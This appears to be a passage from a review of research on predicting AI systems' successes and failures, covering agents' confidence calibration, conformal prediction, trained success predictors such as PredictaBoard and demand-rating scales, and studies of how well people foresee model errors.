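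Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Anthropic's Claude models did best on both benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated on GAIA. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident there. The τ-bench results are worse than the main text suggests. An appendix caption describes all the agents as severely overconfident, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models.

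Discrimination on GAIA did not improve noticeably, and it was worse in some of the most recent models. On τ-bench it generally improved, perhaps because the simulated customer's replies hint at whether things are going well. The appendix also shows that discarding the answers with the lowest confidence usually raised the accuracy of the rest on GAIA, though modestly. On τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding answers at random for most models, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some benefit, so the improvement in discrimination there started from almost nothing and remains small.

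Twenty-six tasks are also very few for this purpose. If an agent solves 20 of them and its confidence is random, the AUROC from one run will have a standard error of about 0.14, so a score of 0.7 could easily be luck. Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. A smaller problem is that the paper's printed formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties. For the 50 answers above, it gives 0.38 instead of 0.56. If the paper's software follows the formula literally, models that favour round numbers look worse than they are.

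The paper suggests that calibration has improved while discrimination on GAIA has not because developers now train models to be less overconfident, though it cannot confirm this because the companies keep their methods private. Rising accuracy may also be part of the explanation. If a model always reports 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 50% to 85%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.05, even though its confidence still doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. The paper's overall predictability score, 1 minus the Brier score, has the same weakness, because a model that always reports its average success rate gets a better Brier score as that rate approaches 100%.

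Repeatability was low in every model. Larger models were often no more repeatable than small ones, and sometimes less, possibly because they have more ways to approach a problem. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. When repeatability is low, an agent's confidence has to vary with the run as well as the task to be useful. If an agent solves a task on three runs out of five but gives the same confidence rating each time, the rating cannot distinguish the successes from the failures.

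### Asking before, during and after

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the timing of a confidence estimate matters. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems that usually require changes to several files. For each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The agent, which could never run the code, saw only the task and the existing code in one condition and also saw the finished solution in another.

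| Model | Actual success rate | Mean estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Every model predicted a far higher success rate than it achieved. Estimates made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than later ones, even though the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing agent's confidence and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the agent saw code that was wrong. With 100 tasks, though, the differences in AUROC are well within the range of chance, so we can conclude only that seeing the solution gave no clear advantage.

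Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three-quarters of the way through, and GPT's also fell. But confidence dropped about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so a supervisor who stopped every run with falling confidence would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration somewhat, cutting the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost. GPT's estimates fell on successes and failures alike, which Platt scaling had achieved at lower cost. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further on failures, as a supervisor would want, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

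Claude Opus 4.5 is thus well calibrated on GAIA but overestimates its success by 34 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro. The two studies measured confidence differently, as one had the agent rate its own work and the other used a fresh reviewer. Task difficulty probably matters as well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models on a variety of reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Their confidence varied less with difficulty than their success rate did. A calibration figure therefore applies only to a model on a particular set of tasks, and a buyer with harder tasks should expect worse calibration.

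Small chances of error accumulate over long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will complete 10 steps without error about 90% of the time but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. When steps are not independent, multiplying the confidence of each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, which Lin and colleagues illustrate with a coin. Suppose an agent's two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step and the product is 25%, but the agent completes the task half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the calibrated confidence for each step and the product are unchanged, but the agent never completes the task.

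They therefore recommend measuring confidence in the final result at several checkpoints and scoring each checkpoint separately. In their experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple forecast based only on the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run, when a supervisor might most want a warning.

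### Whether more reasoning helps

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) presents evidence that this gives them a better sense of their own errors. It attributes the improvement to the slow reasoning itself, and notes that these models often write phrases like "I think" and "maybe" before answering, which other models rarely do.

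*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident when tested on statements about climate science to which experts had attached levels of confidence. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the harm came from giving the same reasoning model a larger budget, and reasoning models still did best in the climate study. The study also measured agreement with the experts' confidence rather than whether the models were right.

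The gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy varies widely from test to test. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which overconfidence ranged from 20 to 60 percentage points. Moore found that reasoning models give more finely graded estimates, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found no significant advantage for them in predictability on GAIA, so their calibration still needs to be checked.

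### Conformal prediction

All of these methods produce a number that may be unreliable. Conformal prediction instead starts from the required reliability and produces a set of possible answers that meets it.

For example, a program might route complaints to one of five departments and give each department a score between 0 and 1. For each of 99 past complaints, a clerk records the program's "miss", which is 1 minus the score it gave the correct department. The 90th smallest miss is 0.85. For each new complaint, she lists every department with a score of at least 0.15, since its miss would be 0.85 or less if it were the correct one. The list may contain one department for an easy complaint and four for a hard one.

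The list will contain the correct department at least 90% of the time. If nothing distinguishes the new complaint from the 99 old ones in advance, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the misses are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct department is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the scores are bad, though bad scores lead to long lists.

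Exchangeability is the assumption that nothing distinguishes the new case in advance. Formally, every ordering of the cases must be equally likely. The assumption fails if the firm reorganises its departments or a faulty product brings in a new kind of complaint. Lin and colleagues explain that it fits agents poorly, because each step depends on earlier ones and the agent's decisions change what it encounters next. Statisticians have extended the method to certain known shifts and to small departures from exchangeability, but the standard versions do not cover an agent's whole run.

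The 90% is also an average over both the possible choices of 99 past complaints and the complaints themselves. With any particular 99, the true figure will typically fall within about three points of 90%. Averaging over the complaints themselves is a more serious problem. Suppose nine in ten are in English and the rest in Welsh. If the list contains the correct department for 95% of the English complaints but only 45% of the Welsh ones, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee still holds, even though the list omits the correct department for more than half of the Welsh complaints.

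The clerk can fix this by keeping a separate record for Welsh, if she has enough Welsh complaints and thinks to check by language. She cannot keep one for every combination of language, product and customer age, because the groups soon become too small, and a single complaint gives her nothing to average. Ordinary calibration has the same limitation, since answers given with 90% confidence may be right 95% of the time for one group and 45% for another.

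### Using confidence to decide what people check

The best case for calibration as an oversight standard is that it helps a supervisor decide which answers to accept and which to check. Suppose a check costs $1 and an undetected error costs $10. Accepting an answer that has probability c of being right costs $10 × (1 − c) on average, so accepting is cheaper than checking whenever c is above 0.9. The supervisor can use stated confidence for c only if it matches actual accuracy. If answers given with 90% confidence are correct only 55% of the time, accepting each one costs $4.50 on average, and it would be cheaper to check them all.

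Discrimination determines how much checking the rule saves. A calibrated system that always reports 70% never reaches the 90% line, so people check everything. If a check cost $4, the line would fall to 60%, and people would accept every answer unchecked, including the 30% that are wrong. The reported confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors in either case. Yet a developer could meet any limit on calibration error by printing the average success rate beside every answer.

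How confident an agent should be before acting without asking also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent might be 90% sure in both cases, but it should interrupt the user only before sending the email. A single confidence threshold for all actions will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

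Another problem is that the confidence estimate usually comes from the system being supervised. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, the errors were mostly overconfident, which is the dangerous direction. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Checking with another company's model would not have helped much. Before the attempt, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and their shared prediction was right in only 13% of those.

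A system can also lose its calibration without changing. The daylight robot's display is calibrated over a year, but if half of December's deliveries are after dark, only 50% succeed and the display still reads 70%. A dispatcher who judges by the time of day is as accurate in December as in June, because she relies on what causes the failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue more generally that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change. Commercial models change often, so a certificate of calibration might not stay valid for long.

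Some newer methods appear to carry over better to new settings. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents' miscalibration depends on the type of tool they use, and trained agents with rewards for both accuracy and calibration. The improvement carried over from a controlled setting to noisy web searches and to mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a separate model to the record of an agent's whole run and reports gains on new tasks without retraining. These results are encouraging, but they come from the methods' developers, and improving on a poor baseline is easier than meeting a fixed limit in a new setting. To know whether "90%" still means 90% on her own tasks, a user has to score some of them. Measuring that one figure to within three percentage points would take about 400 scored tasks.

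## Trained predictors of success on single tasks

A user who doesn't trust a system's own confidence estimates can judge it by its record instead, as the dispatcher did when she noticed that the daylight robot fails after dark. An assessor does this on a larger scale. It learns from a system's past results which tasks the system gets right, then forecasts the chance of success on each new task before the system starts it.

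### Building an assessor

The builder needs a large set of tasks with known answers. She runs the system on all of them and records a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. She also describes each task by a list of numbers, its features. These may be simple, such as the number of words in a question. They may also form an embedding, a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. She then fits a model that estimates

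a(x) = the chance of success on a task with features x

and tests it on tasks that she kept out of the fitting.

The model can be small. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts tasks by a series of simple tests, such as whether the text is longer than 200 words. With either model, two tasks with the same features get the same forecast, so the features limit how accurate an assessor can be.

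In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark in which assessors aren't allowed to see the system's answers. This distinguishes assessors from programs that check an answer once it exists. Users can avoid paying for answers that an assessor predicts will be wrong, and a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead an assessor that never reads it. The code reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments could be misled in this way because they read the answers.

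An assessor can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, while a checker sees the system's answer and could in principle always be right. A firm can use both, with an assessor to decide which tasks to send to the system and a checker to inspect the answers.

### Ten ranked tasks

Suppose an assessor forecasts a system's success on ten tasks, and someone then runs the system on all ten. The table lists the tasks from highest forecast to lowest.

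| Rank | Forecast | Result | Success rate if the user accepts this task and all those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | Success | 100% |
| 2 | 0.93 | Success | 100% |
| 3 | 0.91 | Success | 100% |
| 4 | 0.88 | Success | 100% |
| 5 | 0.82 | Failure | 80% |
| 6 | 0.77 | Success | 83% |
| 7 | 0.70 | Success | 86% |
| 8 | 0.58 | Failure | 75% |
| 9 | 0.45 | Success | 78% |
| 10 | 0.30 | Failure | 70% |

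The accuracy-rejection curve plots the last column against the share of tasks the user rejects. It starts at the system's overall accuracy, 70% here, and with a good assessor it tends to rise as the user rejects more. Rejecting the bottom three tasks raises the success rate to 86%, and rejecting the bottom six raises it to 100%.

The predictably valid region is the largest share of tasks that the user can accept while keeping the error rate among them within her tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, she can accept seven of ten tasks, since one error in seven is 14%, and the region is 70%. With a tolerance of 10%, she can accept only four, and the region is 40%.

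Unlike repeatability and the Brier score, this measure doesn't give a perfect score to a system that always fails. Such a system has a region of zero, since the user can't accept any of its tasks. A manager can also use the measure to see how much of the work the system can take on. The region depends on the system's accuracy as well as the assessor's skill, so a system that is right 96% of the time has a region of 100% at a 5% tolerance even without an assessor.

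At strict tolerances, the result depends on the few tasks at the top of the ranking. Suppose tasks 1 and 5 swapped places. At a 20% tolerance, the region would still be 70%, because the user would accept the same seven tasks. At a 10% tolerance, it would fall from 40% to zero, because the top task would now be a failure and she would need nine successes before the next failure to bring the failure rate down to 10%.

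The example also relies on hindsight, because the user chose the cut-off after seeing the results. In practice she has to choose it based on past tasks, and a short record can mislead her. A system that fails half the time will still get four out of four tasks right about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate above her cut-off is below 5%, she would need to see 59 accepted tasks in a row without an error. PredictaBoard also computes the region from test results, which slightly overstates the assessors' performance, mostly at strict tolerances.

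### Results for 492 pairs

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected results for 41 language models: 38 open models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They turned each question into an embedding in four ways and fitted three kinds of predictor, called assessors, to each embedding, which gave 492 (41 × 4 × 3) pairs of a language model and an assessor. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and tested them on another part. They also tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that the assessors had not seen.

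Most of the assessors performed close to chance, and some did worse. The best reached an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score of about 0.15. Winkler's score rescales the Brier score so that always forecasting the model's average success rate earns 0 and perfect prediction earns 1.

The best pairs had a large predictably valid region at a 20% tolerance. This took little predictive skill, because the most accurate model already got 75% of the questions right. The region shrank sharply at 10% and 5%, and at stricter tolerances it was almost empty for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance.

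A rough calculation shows why the region shrinks so fast. If a model has 75% accuracy, its assessor has an AUROC of 0.7, and the assessor's scores for successes and failures form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the user can accept about 82% of the questions at a 20% tolerance, 24% at 10% and only 3% at 5%.

The regions were even smaller on BIG-Bench Hard. Part of the drop may be due to missing models, since BIG-Bench Hard had no results for the three GPT-4o versions, one of which was the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro. But the assessors' own scores also got worse, especially in calibration, so unfamiliar questions probably caused much of the drop.

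Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the worst misses of an assessor for GPT-4o. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong despite a high forecast of success were short and often looked easy. Those it got right despite a low forecast were long, and many concerned law or engineering. For example, the assessor gave GPT-4o only a 0.35 chance of correctly answering a question about a shop owner who took cash from Detroit to Canada without reporting it. The researchers conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and that the misses were due to GPT-4o, but ten examples are too few to establish that. The assessor may have learned little more than that long legal questions are hard, and a better one might have detected what made the short questions difficult.

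Weak models were hard to forecast. Every assessor with a high AUROC was paired with an accurate model. For weak models, richer embeddings made the forecasts worse, which suggests that the assessors were fitting accidental patterns in the training data. Weak models may be hard to forecast because they get many multiple-choice answers right by luck, which no feature of a question can predict.

PredictaBoard is best read as a baseline, because its language models are now old and its assessors are simple programs whose only input is an embedding of the question.

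### Rating what a task demands

An embedding captures what a question is about, but not directly how hard it is. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed features that do capture difficulty. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Several of its authors also worked on PredictaBoard and *Predictable artificial intelligence*, so much of the evidence on assessors comes from the people who proposed them.

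The method uses 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question from 0 to 5+ on one kind of demand:

- Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe.
- Five cover knowledge of broad fields, such as the natural sciences.
- Two cover things that make a question harder without calling for more ability: how unusual it is and how long it takes.

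A nineteenth number is a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. A question with four options scores 75%, the chance that a random guess is wrong. GPT-4o produces all the ratings. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good), though all five co-wrote the paper.

GPT-4o can rate a question that no AI system has tried. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, normally can't, because it estimates a question's difficulty from who answered it correctly. Its estimates also depend on who took the test, and the group of AI systems available to test changes every few months.

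Zhou and colleagues want the levels to have an absolute meaning. As a rule of thumb, each step up divides the share of people who can answer by ten, so about one person in a thousand can answer a level 4 question. The ratings don't always fit this rule. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 on the scale for modelling other minds for the Sally–Anne test. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Most schoolchildren can answer that. Such errors hardly affect the forecasts, because a random forest uses only the order of the levels, but they weaken the claim that a 4 on one scale is comparable to a 4 on another.

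The ratings also yield an ability profile for each model. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers keep only the questions where no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate against the level of knowledge required and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, as with METR's time horizon. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Doing the same on every scale gives a profile of 18 numbers.

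Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demands gives a rough forecast that a person can follow. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, demands levels 2 and 1, and the model got 90.5% of these questions right. The hard problems in OlymMATH, an olympiad mathematics benchmark, demand levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% of them right.

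The ability estimates for the strongest models are partly guesswork, because the battery has few questions at level 5. To make the curves come down, the researchers add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The battery contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained one random forest on the 19 ratings and another on embeddings. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model to predict success from the text of the question. They tested all three assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table shows the average AUROC, with the calibration error (ECE) in brackets. The averages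 give more weight to more accurate language models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Retrained Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings only match the Llama assessor on AUROC, but they are better calibrated. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training takes about 4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama assessor. The ratings' advantage is clearer on new benchmarks, where the embeddings score slightly below chance.

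*Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, a blog post from Microsoft, where some of the preprint's authors work, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for the method on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint's tables give AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, but an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts are correct.

The bell-curve calculation gives a better idea of how useful these scores are to a user. For a model with 75% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.84 gives a predictably valid region of about 65% at a 10% tolerance and 39% at 5%. An AUROC of 0.75, which the method achieves on new benchmarks, reduces these regions to about 41% and 12%. A firm that could tolerate a 5% error rate would then need another way to do about 88% of the work.

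Current models may be harder to forecast than the averages suggest. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Most leading models now reason this way, so o1 is probably the better guide to them. The researchers attribute the declines to the battery, which they say has too few very hard questions and lacks some combinations of demands. They expect a fuller battery to make forecasts on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar tasks, which is plausible but not yet shown.

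Mixing easy and hard benchmarks also makes a high AUROC easier to reach. GPT-4o got 98.9% of the questions right on a benchmark of date arithmetic and 34.4% on OmniMath, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics. In an equal mix of the two, a forecaster who knew only which benchmark each question came from would have an AUROC of 0.86, even though she could not distinguish between questions within either benchmark. This may help explain why embeddings reached 0.81 on the battery, while PredictaBoard's assessors, which also used embeddings, reached at most about 0.7 on MMLU-Pro alone. Knowing that olympiad problems are harder than date arithmetic helps a firm with very varied work, but a firm that sends its system a thousand similar insurance claims needs to know which of those claims the system is likely to get wrong.

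The results also don't cover ambiguous questions, which real users do ask. The researchers removed 27% of the battery's original 21,996 questions, mostly because GPT-4o suspected a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, or because two AI graders disagreed on whether an answer was right. Removing them was reasonable, since a faulty key would make any assessor seem less accurate than it is.

### Agents and long tasks

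All of these assessors forecast single answers to written questions. An agent that spends an hour repairing software can fail in many more ways, but its tasks also give an assessor more information. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026) adapt item response theory to coding agents. In this theory, the chance of success depends on the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. They estimate the difficulty from features that a language model extracts from the task, so no agent has to attempt it first. They also split an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. A developer can therefore forecast the success of a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold.

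Some of their features come from the correct solution and the tests for the finished code. A benchmark designer has both, but a user with an unsolved bug doesn't have the solution. Their results with all the features therefore may not hold for an ordinary user's forecasts.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of the task. It reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. That is within the range reported for predictors that closely monitor the agent's work. Some of those predictors may therefore owe much of their performance to recognising hard tasks and comparatively little to detecting when a run goes wrong. Recognising hard tasks is enough for deciding whether to give an agent a job, but a supervisor who wants to stop a failing run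 halfway needs to know how this attempt is going compared with other attempts at the same task.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a simple program for each task, using earlier runs, to tell successful runs of that task from failed ones. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. Because the runs were all of the same task, differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. The method needs earlier runs of the task, so they also trained a more general model, Precog-RM, which needs only a few examples. They report that it works on new tasks and new agents. It often made confident forecasts long before the run ended.

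Ready-made measures of uncertainty did less well in *Last Step Matters* (2026), where they were of limited use for predicting failure early in long searches for information. Agents often abandoned one line of search and started another, which may be why early uncertainty was a poor guide to the final answer. The two findings are compatible, because Gill and colleagues' programs learned from the outcomes of past runs, whereas an uncertainty measure only reflects how unsure the agent is at the time.

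PredictaBoard's rules also allow an assessor to use a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a question. For example, activations might show whether the model recognises the person it has to write about. The 492 baseline pairs don't use activations, so their weak results aren't evidence against this approach. However, the assessor would need access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to customers. It would also have to run at least part of the model on each question, which reduces the saving from rejecting tasks early.

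### Assessors as a standard

A rule based on assessors could, for example, require that a given assessor accept at least 60% of a hospital's requests and that the system make errors on no more than 5% of those accepted. An inspector could check this from records without relying on the system's stated confidence. The rule would also be harder to game than a limit on calibration error. Reporting the average success rate for every task could satisfy that limit, but it would not separate the safe tasks from the others.

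The hospital would first need enough data to train a predictor. Each assessor in the general-scales study was trained on about 14,500 graded answers by the model in question, and few hospitals have that many requests with known correct answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to methods that share data between language models, so that each new model has to attempt fewer tasks. With the method in *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), a new model doesn't have to attempt any. The study recorded 500 attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation and had 100 open models calculate how likely they would be to take each recorded step. A model's success rate could then be forecast from these likelihoods and data on the other 99 models. This would be an easy first check on a new model, but it forecasts only an average, and the hospital needs a prediction for each request.

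Model updates are a harder problem, because an assessor that reads only the task gives the same forecast before and after the update. If the new version fails on different tasks, the assessor will keep accepting tasks that are no longer safe. The hospital can watch for this by grading a sample of the accepted tasks, and about 200 would usually be enough to reveal a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. Improvements are easier to miss, because the system never attempts the tasks that the assessor rejects. Nobody will find out that the new version can do them unless someone tests it on a few of them. An assessor that uses activations might fail more abruptly, because retraining a model can change what its internal numbers mean.

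An assessor also forecasts only the outcome its builder recorded, so one trained on delivery times would give no warning about the robot that cuts through private gardens. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that the same framework could use safety scores in place of correct answers. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* looks forward to scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. It is a forum post by a co-author of the general-scales paper, who admits to a likely bias in that paper's favour. Either extension would need records of the relevant behaviour. Someone would have to check every delivery for trespass, and the robot would have to trespass often enough for an assessor to learn when it happens.

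## Whether people can foresee a system's successes and failures

Oversight rules usually put a person in charge of an AI system, whether or not anyone has built an assessor for it. That person decides which tasks to hand over and when to step in, so the rules work only if she has some idea of what the system will get right.

Researchers can test people much as they test assessors. They show someone a task, and perhaps a few of the system's past answers, and ask how likely the system is to succeed. They then compare the forecasts with the results. Some studies ask only after the system has answered, when the person can also check the answer.

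### Early tests with GPT-4 and its contemporaries

An early public test was a web game, Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023). Players see 28 questions, from the capital of France to the best move in a chess position, and enter the probability that GPT-4 answered each one correctly. The game scores each forecast by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a player who enters 50% every time scores 0.69. On Carlini's results page, players' average loss is higher than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions and about 1.4 across all of them.

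Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Carlini's GPT-4 forecasting game as evidence that people only marginally beat random guessing. By log loss, the average player did much worse than someone who always answered 50%. But log loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. A player who is 99% sure every time and right 80% of the time scores about 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 for always answering 50%. The scores are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of ignorance. The questions may also be unusually hard to forecast, since Carlini invites visitors to submit ones that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses. He warns that the game covers only the launch version of GPT-4.

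Carlini's players had to forecast from the question alone, whereas regular users have seen a system answer other questions and generalise from those. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise in this way. People recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in fields such as law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

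People can generalise wrongly about what a model can do, even when it is very capable. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics and gets wrong answers, although the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

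To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When successes and failures counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model, scored lowest, at 0.466. When unexpected failures carried a heavy penalty, as suits a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

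The evidence for that reversal is weak. The gap is 0.013 on a sample of 500 question pairs, and the expectations came from a program trained on the survey responses rather than directly from people. The scores look more like those of a forecaster who hardly distinguishes between questions. If successes and failures counted equally, someone who gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly would score 0.57 for a model with 80% accuracy and 0.46 for one with 35%. With the heavy penalty, the same forecaster would score between 0.38 and 0.39 for both. If so, GPT-4 did well in the first comparison mostly because it was right more often, and people had little idea which questions any of the models would get wrong.

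One reason may be that people judge difficulty by their own experience. In one of the study's examples, people saw Llama-2 (70B), an open model from Meta, answer an economics question correctly and became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared how difficult people found questions with how often several families of models got them wrong. The models did better on questions that people found easy, so a person's sense of difficulty is some guide. But the larger and more heavily tuned models made errors even on the easiest questions, so a supervisor could not safely leave all questions below a certain difficulty unchecked.

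In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read models' explanations and judge whether their answers were correct. People's estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

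### Supervising newer models and agents

The models in those studies are now old, and people increasingly supervise agents that hand over finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of checks in two more. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a defect that the researchers had hidden. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

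They failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, though some of that time presumably went into the repair. A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

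The researchers planted the defects, so the experiment can't measure how often real agents make such errors. It also tests whether people can detect a failure rather than forecast one, although a confidence rating is in effect a forecast of how the finished program will perform.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) suggests that people may not judge a model by how well it performs, even after using it for three tasks. Each of the 162 participants worked with one of six language models after reading a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The quality of the work depended on the model's true ability, but participants' performance did not predict how their impressions of the model changed. Those changes depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The evidence on foresight is indirect, because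 the study measured general impressions rather than forecasts.

These newer experiments show that people remain overconfident when they can inspect the work. The work has also become harder to check. Anyone can look up the capital of France, but participants in the programming study had to find a defect in code that had already passed its checks. None of the experiments asked people to forecast a current agent's success before it started, so they can't show whether people have become better forecasters since Carlini's game.

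### Simulatability

An explanation might help people predict a system's answers to questions they haven't seen if it showed them how the system makes its decisions. Simulatability is the extent to which someone can make these predictions. Researchers usually test it by altering a question and asking people to predict the system's new answer.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled her about the model, even though both answers are correct.

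Some of an explanation's apparent value may come from the question itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore describes a test in two phases. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and forecasts the new answer. She then forecasts it again with the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the gain from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

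normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or one third, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

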